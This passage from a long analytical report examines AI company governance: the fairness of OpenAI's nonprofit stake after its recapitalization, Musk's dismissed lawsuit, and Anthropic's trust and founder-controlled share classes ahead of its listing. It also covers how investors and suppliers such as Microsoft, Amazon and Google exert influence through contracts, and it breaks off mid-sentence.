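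The caps may also have affected V itself. OpenAI maintained that it couldn't raise the capital it needed with them. If so, 26% of a larger company should be compared with the residual of a smaller one. Suppose the invented company would have distributed $300 billion with its caps, leaving $100 billion for the nonprofit. The nonprofit gains from removing them if the total then exceeds $385 billion, a rise of 28%. If the company would have distributed $1 trillion with its caps, the total has to more than triple for the nonprofit to gain. The exchange therefore looks best for the nonprofit if OpenAI was headed for modest success, and worst if the company's own forecasts about AGI are right.

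### Was the charity underpaid?

The critics start from those forecasts. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz called the deal potentially the largest theft in human history. He argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, and that a fair exchange would have given it more than half of the shares. With caps of $275 billion, the nonprofit's old claim would be worth half of a $550 billion total and more than half of any larger total. His figure is therefore not extravagant, though it assumes that OpenAI succeeds on a large scale.

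The nonprofit permanently lost its unlimited claim on profits above the cap. Under the old rules, if OpenAI captured a large share of the world's wealth, almost all of it would have gone to a charity with a duty to humanity. Now 74% or more goes to other shareholders, whatever the total. Not For Private Gain, whose signatories include the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and lawyers at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, argues that the deal would be acceptable if the stake and warrant together matched the expected value of the old claim, but that this is unlikely and anything less is a loss for the public.

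OpenAI replies that the nonprofit now gets resources sooner and with more certainty. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Two OpenAI executives, Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam, defended the deal at an event that week, and OpenAI stressed in its write-up that the Foundation could start using its resources immediately. Under the old waterfall, it might have waited decades for anything beyond its small capped stake. OpenAI had also warned its first investors that money might not mean much after AGI. If that is right, a dollar in 2026 is worth more to a charity than many dollars later.

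Schizer's testimony for Musk supports this reply, although he meant it as a criticism of the old arrangement. If the nonprofit would have received only about 2.2% of the first $275 billion under that arrangement, then 26% of everything from the first dollar was considerably better for it unless OpenAI did spectacularly well.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy observed that most of the Foundation's $130 billion existed only on paper, as shares in a private company. Before it can make large grants, the Foundation has to sell shares or borrow against them. Until OpenAI lists its shares, the Foundation can sell only to buyers the company can find.

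Nobody has published a valuation that would settle whether the nonprofit received fair value. Aguilar and Bracy write that no independent appraiser confirmed that it did, and they warn that a court or regulator could later order OpenAI to hand over more equity. Delaware did hire the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser to analyze the deal, and OpenAI says that its nonprofit board had independent advisers too. The official announcements include none of these advisers' figures. California's agreement not to object is expressly based on information from OpenAI, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and the agreement would lose that basis if the information proved wrong.

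Musk's failed bid provides a rough outside check on what the Foundation received. The Foundation's $130 billion stake was worth a third more than the $97.4 billion he had offered, and the Foundation kept control, which his group would have taken. But the Foundation received a smaller share of the company's value, 26%, while the bid equaled 29% of the $340 billion valuation that OpenAI was discussing with investors at the time.

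The nonprofit probably gained from the cap's removal if OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, but probably lost if OpenAI becomes what its founders said it might, which is the outcome the cap was meant for.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI before it announced any of this. He filed in a California state court in February 2024 and then in federal court that August. Judge Gonzalez Rogers picked three of his dozens of claims for an early trial because of their public importance. He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by misusing the $38 million he gave for a charitable purpose, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach.

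Elon Musk asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay their gains, reportedly between $134 billion and $150 billion, to the nonprofit. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI answered that his gifts were unconditional, so there was no trust to breach, and that he was trying to damage a competitor to his own AI company.

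The trial ran from April 27 to May 18, 2026. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they answered only the first question on the verdict form.

According to FindLaw, the time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in August 2024, so he had to show that he discovered the breach no earlier than August 2021 and the enrichment no earlier than August 2022. He testified that he realized OpenAI had become a profit-making business only in 2022, when he heard that Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. The jurors didn't accept this. By 2022 OpenAI had had a for-profit arm for three years, and Altman had sent Musk the draft terms for it in 2018. The claim against Microsoft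 failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim.

The jury was only advisory, so the decision was up to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She immediately adopted the jury's finding, said that substantial evidence supported it, and dismissed the claims because they were filed too late. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit appeals court. It is unclear whether he has filed it. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what someone knew and when.

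The verdict left almost every question in this section open. The court did not decide whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders broke one, or whether 26% was a fair exchange for the old claim. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the court also never reached OpenAI's defense that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival. Even OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, acknowledged that the decision did not resolve whether the company had stayed true to its mission. Musk's remaining claims were still pending after the trial.

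A private donor's missed deadline also does not settle what the states may do. In the October 2025 agreement, California's attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". Aguilar and Bracy reported in July 2026 that his office, responding to a public records request, had confirmed it was still investigating OpenAI.

### The stake and the stock market listing in 2026

The Foundation's stake has gained value despite dilution by new investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported the largest fundraising since the recapitalization. At that valuation, the new investors' $122 billion bought 14.3% of the company. If nothing else changed, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion. It may be closer to 23% for now, because $35 billion of Amazon's investment depended on OpenAI going public or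 reaching a technical milestone.

The *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous spreadsheet that circulated online that April, puts the Foundation's stake at 25.8%, or $220 billion, which would mean it had hardly been diluted. Circlo reports that someone seems to have assembled the table from public filings and data on private share sales, so the lower estimate is safer. Brockman testified in May that the nonprofit had equity worth over $150 billion, which is consistent with either estimate.

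*OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI was discussing raising another $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. At $1.4 trillion, the Foundation would own a little under 22%, worth about $305 billion, and the share price would be about 2.3 times its level at the recapitalization. The price would have to rise more than fourfold again by 2040 for the warrant to pay anything. Issuing stock to staff would lower all these estimates somewhat.

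If OpenAI eventually distributes $1.4 trillion, the nonprofit's old claim to profits above the 2023 caps would have paid it over $1.1 trillion. But if all the money OpenAI raised in 2026 had come with caps of six times the investment, the nonprofit would have received less than $400 billion, close to what its shares would bring. Exchanging the claim for shares therefore looks better for the nonprofit the more capital OpenAI needs.

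OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, the company said that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, which he called "an ill-advised moment to go public". In November, Brockman said that OpenAI would be ready in 2027.

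If OpenAI went public, the Foundation could sell shares on the market and still keep control through its Class N stock, however many it sold. According to Aguilar and Bracy, no 501(c)(3) charity has ever taken a company it controls public. Their coalition has asked the SEC to delay the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI discloses what the Foundation's control could cost shareholders. The prospectus would probably also have to state how many shares the Foundation's warrant covers. The public has never seen this number, although the Foundation holds the warrant on its behalf.

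## How does Anthropic separate votes from profits?

Anthropic gave the power to elect most of its directors to a trust that earns nothing from the company's success. When it listed its shares in November 2026, it also gave seven of its founders a majority of the votes on nearly everything else shareholders decide, although they own less than a tenth of the company. Buyers of the public shares got a claim on the profits but almost no say in the company's decisions. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the OpenAI Foundation has a financial interest in the company it controls, with a stake in OpenAI worth about $190 billion.

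### The trust's 2023 design

Anthropic's investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in 2021. By 2023, the company and its lawyers had developed this into the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic explained at the time that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status allows directors to weigh the public interest, but members of the public can't remove a director who ignores it. Anthropic intended the trust to hold directors accountable for considering the public interest.

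Anthropic based its argument on externalities, the effects of a deal on people who took no part in it. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can negotiate or go elsewhere, but the victim of an attack that a criminal planned with an AI model never had that chance. Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme events like this and leave ordinary commercial strategy alone. For instance, they might make sure that executives had an incentive to test new models for catastrophic risks, not just to be first to market.

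The trust's power comes from Class T, a special class of stock that at first let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees have had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

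The LTBT is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees do it badly. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, and the LTBT's aim mirrors Anthropic's own. The lawyers who designed it, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, noted that Anthropic can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Oddly, if the trustees neglected the public, the parties with a clear right to sue them would be the company they are supposed to watch and its investors.

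Anthropic must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong forum writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares. The trustees may ask for any information they reasonably need, though Anthropic can withhold some of it to protect customer confidentiality or avoid clearly unreasonable effort.

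Being warned of a decision does not give Anthropic's trust the power to block it. On most business decisions, the trustees seem able to act only through the directors they elect. Anthropic's prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Under the charter provisions examined, the trust's consent was needed to convert its own stock into ordinary shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust more broadly as able to block important decisions.

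### Trustees with nothing to gain

Class T stock pays nothing, and the trustees can't sell it. If a safety delay cut the value of both companies by 10%, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $19 billion, while Anthropic's trust would lose nothing. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees themselves as financially disinterested, so they should have no financial reason to hurry a release or gamble on very high growth.

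Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since chosen their colleagues by majority vote. The company still has a chance to object to appointments. Under the 2023 design, the trustees had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, and Zinner reports that they must now notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee in advance.

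Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only one of the original five trustees still serving in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the others as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Anthropic had announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment as two earlier trustees left, but he was no longer on the list.

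Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The changes in membership support this. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, but none of the four serving in October had made a career in AI alignment. Stubbs does advise the government on the science of national security, which may help in judging catastrophic risks. But a trustee without technical training will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff report about a model.

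### Five classes of stock

The prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, divides money and votes among five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary holders | Yes | One per share, but together never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly suppliers and other business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
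| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | None | Elects most of the directors |
| F | A company that seven founders own (a single share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Because the trust votes separately, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote lets them fill only three of the seven board seats.

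The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes no matter how many other shares exist, so new Class A shares dilute only the votes of other Class A holders. Those holders' votes are also diluted when a supplier sells Class N stock to an unrelated buyer, because the stock then becomes Class A and gains a vote.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under contracts attached to Anthropic's prospectus, employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. They lose a vote but no money, since the stock has no financial value. OpenAI's 2024 exit terms, by contrast, threatened departing staff with the loss of most of their savings.

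### Who elects the seven directors

The listing changed who fills the board:

| Seats | Who elected them in early October 2026 | Who elects them after the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Common shareholders | The general vote, in which the founders have a majority |
| 1 | Investors holding preferred stock | The general vote, in which the founders have a majority |
| 3 | The trust | The trust alone |
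| 1 | The trust | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee |

Common shareholders had elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei. Preferred investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell's selection by the trust was inferred by elimination. Outside investors therefore lost the only seat they could fill, and the founders gained it.

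Most accounts of the jointly controlled seat describe only part of the procedure. Zinner, who used the final prospectus, counts the seat among the trust's four and adds that it needs a further approval. Ortutay explains that this approval comes from the nominating committee, which must consent before the director can take office or be removed. The trustees therefore need the committee's agreement both to appoint the candidate they choose and to dismiss that director later.

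Employees don't seem to have any part in filling this seat. Class E stock carries a vote only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Mowshowitz thinks the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, but given those limits, the employees' vote probably concerns changes to the trust's powers rather than the choice of a director.

Ortutay reports that the founders are expected to control the nominating committee. They can do so partly because of the trust's own power. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee. The rules exempt a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls its board, according to KSL's Reuters article *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's majority therefore helped give a founder a say in whether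 the trust can fill its fourth seat.

Boards usually pick the members of their own committees, so four directors might be able to change this committee's membership, unless the charter prevents it. But the trust is guaranteed only three directors and needs the committee's consent for the fourth.

The trust has also not always held the board majority it has the right to appoint. Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, which apparently filled the trust's four seats. Jay Kreps, who held one of them, resigned in May, and the trustees had still not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors on each side. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule survived the listing, an empty trust seat favours the founders.

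### Half the votes for a tenth of the money

The founders' company, Founder LLC, has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.68 billion in total.

Calculating that as a percentage requires the total number of shares. Before the listing, Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, so it had about 16.9 billion shares in total. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering, of which about 1.1 billion were new. Suppliers and other technology companies bought another $26 billion worth in a private sale, or 313 million shares if they paid the same $83 per share. The total is just under 18.4 billion, close to the 18 billion implied by the offer price and valuation.

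The seven founders therefore owned about 9.9% of Anthropic before the listing and 9.2% after it. Dario Amodei's share works out at 1.3%, lower than the figure of about 2% in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The prospectus is the better source for a share count, and the press figure came from an unnamed person and may have been rounded or out of date.

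The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Lichtenberg adds that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and keep a say over the Class F share. The table shows how little giving away stock would change the founders' voting power. It assumes that Amazon's and Google's shares are all Class N, which leaves about 12.2 billion Class A shares, and that whoever receives the founders' stock also gets its votes.

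| Founders give away | Share of the company they keep | Value at $83 a share | Share of the general vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9.2% | $139 billion | 57% |
| 80% | 1.8% | $28 billion | 51.5% |
| 98% | 0.2% | $2.8 billion | 50.2% |

The first row is above 50.1% because the founders also vote their ordinary shares. Without the Class F share, they would have about 14% of the general vote today and less than 3% after giving away 80% of their stock. They could then lose all three of their board seats to other shareholders.

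Some charities that own donated Anthropic shares may not vote them independently. The contracts Rijo examined include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities, which gives him more influence over the company even though the charities get the money from those shares.

Separating votes from profits this way has become common. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares Anthropic's plan with that of the software company Palantir. Anthropic is unusual in combining founder control with a trust that has separate power over the board.

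### When the founders disagree or leave

The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A shareholders voted 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes would split the same way, and the proposal would pass with 60% of the total.

Disagreement among the founders would not often trigger this rule. If all seven vote yes or no, at least four must be on the same side, and those four control the whole 50.1% while together owning only about 5% of the company. The public would decide only if some founders abstained, if an even number remained and tied, or if they split among three or more candidates.

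The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Until then, the remaining founders can use it. If only three were left, two of them could decide how to cast a majority of the general vote. If those two had given away 80% of their stock, they would together own about 0.5% of Anthropic.

The group also doesn't include everyone who started the company. Dina (2026) noticed in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the prospectus leaves out Ben Mann. Anthropic replied that it was still fair to call him a co-founder. Public shareholders had no say in who belongs to the group that outvotes them.

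After the Class F share lapses, Class A shareholders will control the general vote, and the board will divide into three groups of similar size. One group will be up for election each year for a three-year term, so a buyer of most of the Class A stock could not replace all the shareholders' directors at one meeting. Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards like this one because they make directors less responsive to shareholders, but Anthropic presumably wants one for that same reason.

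The trust's Class T share does not expire, so the trust should become the strongest force in the company once most of the founders leave, as Mowshowitz also expects. Who sits on the trust therefore matters more in the long run than the trust's present limits suggest.

### Can shareholders still dissolve the trust?

Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust was an experiment and might need correction. It therefore included a "failsafe" that let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained more board seats.

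*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post first published on AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the trust's terms, so outsiders could not tell how easily investors might remove it. If two or three large investors together held the supermajority needed to do so, the trustees would have had to keep them happy.

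In June 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the arrangement. That October, loops found no such power in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was secret until Anthropic published it with its prospectus on October 26.

The trustees can evidently still be overruled, since Mowshowitz wrote after reading the prospectus that the founders and employees can do it together. Anthropic has also planned for the end of the Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if that stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

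The listing probably changed who can use the failsafe. If the supermajority is a share of the general vote, public investors can't reach it without the founders, because shareholders other than the founders have at most 43% combined. The founders could reach it with support from other shareholders. If the threshold were two-thirds, for example, their 57% would be about 10 percentage points short, so they would need a little under a quarter of the other Class A votes.

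That leaves the employees as the main check, assuming their consent is necessary, as Mowshowitz's reading implies. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 but still brought back a dismissed chief executive. Anthropic has given its staff a formal role, but they have a conflict of interest because many of them own stock and they work for the founders whose plans they would be approving.

### Delaying a profitable model

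Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn a lot of money, but a test suggests it may be dangerous. Delaying it by six months would reduce the company's value by 10%, or about $150 billion. The founders would lose about $14 billion of that with their current holdings, or less than $3 billion if they had already given away 80% of their stock.

Investors can do very little to stop Dario Amodei if he wants a delay. As chief executive, he can order it, and only the board can overrule him. Public shareholders can't replace any directors while the founders agree with one another, and holders of Class N stock have no vote. Investors could sell their shares, complain, or sue under public benefit corporation (PBC) law, but directors can easily meet that law's requirements.

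The harder case is when the founders want to release the model and the trustees want to wait. The trustees can't order a delay, but they can ask for the test results, talk to the directors, and replace any of the three directors they alone elect. If those three vote to delay and the three the founders elect vote to release, the jointly chosen director decides.

| The jointly controlled seat | Result | What the losing side can do next |
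| --- | --- | --- |
| Its director backs the delay | The board orders a delay by 4 votes to 3 | The founders can't remove any of the four alone, but may try to overrule the trust with the employees' support |
| Its director backs the release | The model goes out by 4 votes to 3 | The trustees can't remove the deciding director without the nominating committee's consent |
| It is empty | The vote is tied at 3 to 3, and the chief executive decides if the old tie-break rule still applies | The trustees can nominate someone, whom the committee can refuse |

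The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Liddell and Narasimhan, both chosen by the trust. Worrying test results should therefore at least reach directors who don't owe their seats to the founders. OpenAI's equivalent committee has more power because it can stop a release by itself.

A board with four votes for a delay could also dismiss the chief executive, since boards appoint and remove executives. But it would have to consider whether the staff would stay. OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that a majority may not be enough, so Anthropic's directors would have to persuade employees that the danger is real.

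### Protection from whom?

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument for giving them a majority of the general vote is that a listed company otherwise answers to public shareholders, who mostly want the share price to rise. Without the Class F share, an investor who opposed a safety delay could campaign to replace three directors, and a hostile buyer could try to win those seats by buying stock. The share blocks such a campaign unless the founders lose their majority among themselves. The founders' pledge strengthens this argument somewhat, because people who plan to keep a fifth of their stock have less to gain from a rushed release.

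Public shareholders don't necessarily lose money under such arrangements. Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control improves results, because investors accept worse terms from companies they are eager to own, and those may be the better companies.

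The same votes would protect the founders if they changed their minds about safety. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point, because it can't determine the everyday decisions of directors or managers. Trustees who disagree with those decisions have to go to the trouble of removing directors, he said, and "they may not be able to remove a majority". Mowshowitz wrote that the founders will largely run Anthropic "indefinitely".

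The timing is another reason for suspicion. The trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board in February 2026. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported in August that Anthropic was preparing extra votes for its founders, who had never had any, and in September the company asked shareholders to approve them. The planned listing is enough to explain the timing, since it would bring in many outside shareholders. But a share meant only to keep out public investors would not have needed a founder on the committee that can reject one of the trust's directors.

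The listing also weakened one argument for Anthropic's structure. The scholars whose work Fortune covered in June preferred it to OpenAI's because investors could remove guardians who did harm. If removal now depends on the founders, it no longer protects investors from guardians who side with the founders. But that dependence may protect the trust from investors, which matters to anyone who feared that Amazon, Google and a few funds could abolish it.

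Anthropic's directors are well protected from shareholders who want to force a release, but much less able to stop founders who want one. Founders who can't lose an election may still feel they can't afford a delay, because Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the arrangement. The choice of the jointly approved director will be an early sign of how the arrangement works under that pressure. Someone who has publicly disagreed with the founders would give the trustees a real chance of winning a vote, while a close associate of the founders would leave the trustees with three of the seven seats.

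## What power do large investors and suppliers have without votes?

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic's outstanding shares, but neither can vote for directors. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in November 2023 either, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave credible. Any influence such investors have comes mostly from contracts, which can change a company's plans without a vote.

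### Money that depended on restructuring

Investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round of October 2024 could withdraw their money if the company did not become fully for-profit within two years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Computing's *OpenAI’s record funding round comes with strings attached*. In early 2025 OpenAI arranged a $40 billion round, and PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI’s Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring* reported a similar condition on half of the money. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secures $40B in Historic Funding Round* put the conditional amount at $10 billion. SoftBank had promised $30 billion of the total, so the lower figure may describe what SoftBank alone could withhold.

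| Round | Total | At risk without a restructuring | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $6.6 billion, plus interest | October 2026 |
| Early 2025 | $40 billion | $10 billion or $20 billion | End of 2025 |

Based on the higher figure, OpenAI could have lost $26.6 billion of the $46.6 billion in the two rounds, or 57%. The 2024 condition was of a harsher kind because it applied to money OpenAI already had and was probably spending. PYMNTS reported that the company's 2024 revenue was $3.7 billion, so a refund would have equaled about 21 months of revenue at that rate.

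Investors may have pushed OpenAI to restructure by attaching conditions to their funding, though the conditions alone don't show that they forced it. *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* (Hays, 2024) reported that OpenAI's unusual structure was making it harder to raise more money. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) noted that when the recapitalization closed, about two months before the 2025 deadline, OpenAI gained access to all the money that SoftBank, Thrive and other investors had promised on that condition.

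But Altman's plan to take control from the nonprofit's board was already in the news in September 2024, before the first of these rounds closed, so the investors were holding OpenAI to something its leaders already wanted. Their conditions made it more expensive to reconsider, because a board that had second thoughts in the summer of 2025 would have had to find billions of dollars to act on them.

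Investors also didn't get all they had hoped for. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised the AI company Stability AI on its fundraising, told Transformer in *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that removing the charity's control would significantly improve OpenAI's value to investors. Two attorneys general insisted that the charity keep control, and it did, but the investors still provided the money. Most likely, investors used their funding to determine the timetable and what happened to the profit caps, while the states determined who kept control.

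Amazon's later agreement to invest $50 billion in OpenAI was also partly conditional, with $35 billion depending on the company going public or reaching a technical milestone. Altman still put off the listing, so the condition has evidently not been enough to make him go public sooner.

### Microsoft's commercial rights

Besides its capped share of OpenAI's profits, Microsoft had a share of revenue, a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, and rights over where OpenAI bought its computing power.

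A revenue share is a percentage of sales, calculated before costs are deducted. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI expected sales of $29.4 billion in 2026. At a 20% rate, it would owe $5.9 billion on those sales even if it lost money that year, while a profit share would pay nothing. A partner with a revenue share loses income whenever a product comes out late, even if the product would have lost money.

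These rights gave Microsoft something close to a veto over the restructuring. Nolan described the nearly year-long talks with Microsoft as OpenAI's main obstacle to completing it. Microsoft could not outvote the nonprofit, but OpenAI needed it to exchange its old claims for new ones, so Microsoft could demand more in return. Along with its 27% stake, it received a longer licence and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

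The terms have changed twice since the autumn of 2025. ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light* set out the October 2025 version, and Microsoft (2026) announced the current one on April 27, 2026:

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI alone | An independent expert panel must verify it | Payments no longer depend on it |
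| Licence to models and products | Did not cover models built after AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | OpenAI could try to end them by declaring AGI | Until AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Computing | Microsoft had first refusal | No first refusal, but some products only on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, with products normally reaching Azure first |

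### What did the AGI clause protect?

The original clause was meant to keep a commercial partner from owning the most powerful technology OpenAI might build. Once OpenAI had AGI, the charity was supposed to decide what happened next, free of obligations to Microsoft.

This made the date of AGI's arrival worth a great deal of money. If OpenAI sold $100 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20% of it, declaring AGI at the start of 2028 instead of making payments through 2030 would save OpenAI $60 billion at Microsoft's expense. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would use a high-performing model as an excuse to declare AGI early. An honest declaration would have looked as suspicious as a dishonest one, and a board that depended on Microsoft for computing might have hesitated to declare AGI at all.

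The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft addressed the problem of trust by having an expert panel, rather than OpenAI, decide whether AGI had been reached. This also took the decision away from OpenAI's nonprofit. The same agreement extended Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI, with what the companies called appropriate safety guardrails, so the panel's verdict would no longer have kept such a model from Microsoft. Its effects would have been mostly financial, ending Microsoft's exclusive rights, the revenue share, and Microsoft's access to the confidential research methods behind the models, which was due to lapse in 2030 in any case.

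The rest of the clause ended soon afterward. On February 27, 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. But under the April terms, payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026) and The Decoder both took to mean that the clause no longer applied.

In between, OpenAI had agreed to sell through Amazon's cloud and to buy two gigawatts' worth of computing on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Amazon had planned its $50 billion investment. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft suggested it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. The April terms removed the grounds for a dispute by letting OpenAI sell through any cloud. Microsoft also stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

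The mission lost more in October 2025, when Microsoft's licence first extended beyond AGI, than in April 2026. The April revision has some advantages. OpenAI no longer has a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft no longer has one to resist. The payments are capped and have an end date, and OpenAI can take its business to other companies. But if OpenAI built a model in 2029 that its Foundation thought too dangerous for anyone to sell, no published term would exclude it from the licence. The Foundation would have to rely on its committee's power to block a release and on guardrails whose content the companies have not specified.

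### Suppliers with shares in Anthropic

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, also sell it computing power. According to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the listing and Google held 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. At the offer price of $83, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion.

Amazon has more to come. Years ago it lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, loans that turn into shares, at a price of about $3.37 a share. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, worked out that notes with a face value of $6.2 billion had become a claim on 1.84 billion shares, worth $152.8 billion at the offer price. A contract limits Amazon to 12% of the company, presumably on a different count of shares from the one that gives 14.6%, so most of the notes have not yet converted. If they all did,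 Amazon would own 23.6%. (The percentages here use the 13.2 billion shares outstanding. The $1.5 trillion valuation rests on about 18.1 billion, because it includes shares Anthropic may still have to issue, Amazon's among them.)

If a safety problem cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, Amazon's holdings, including its unconverted notes, would lose about $29 billion in value. Amazon could complain, but without votes it couldn't remove anyone.

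Seven suppliers then bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside the listing, at the price the public paid:

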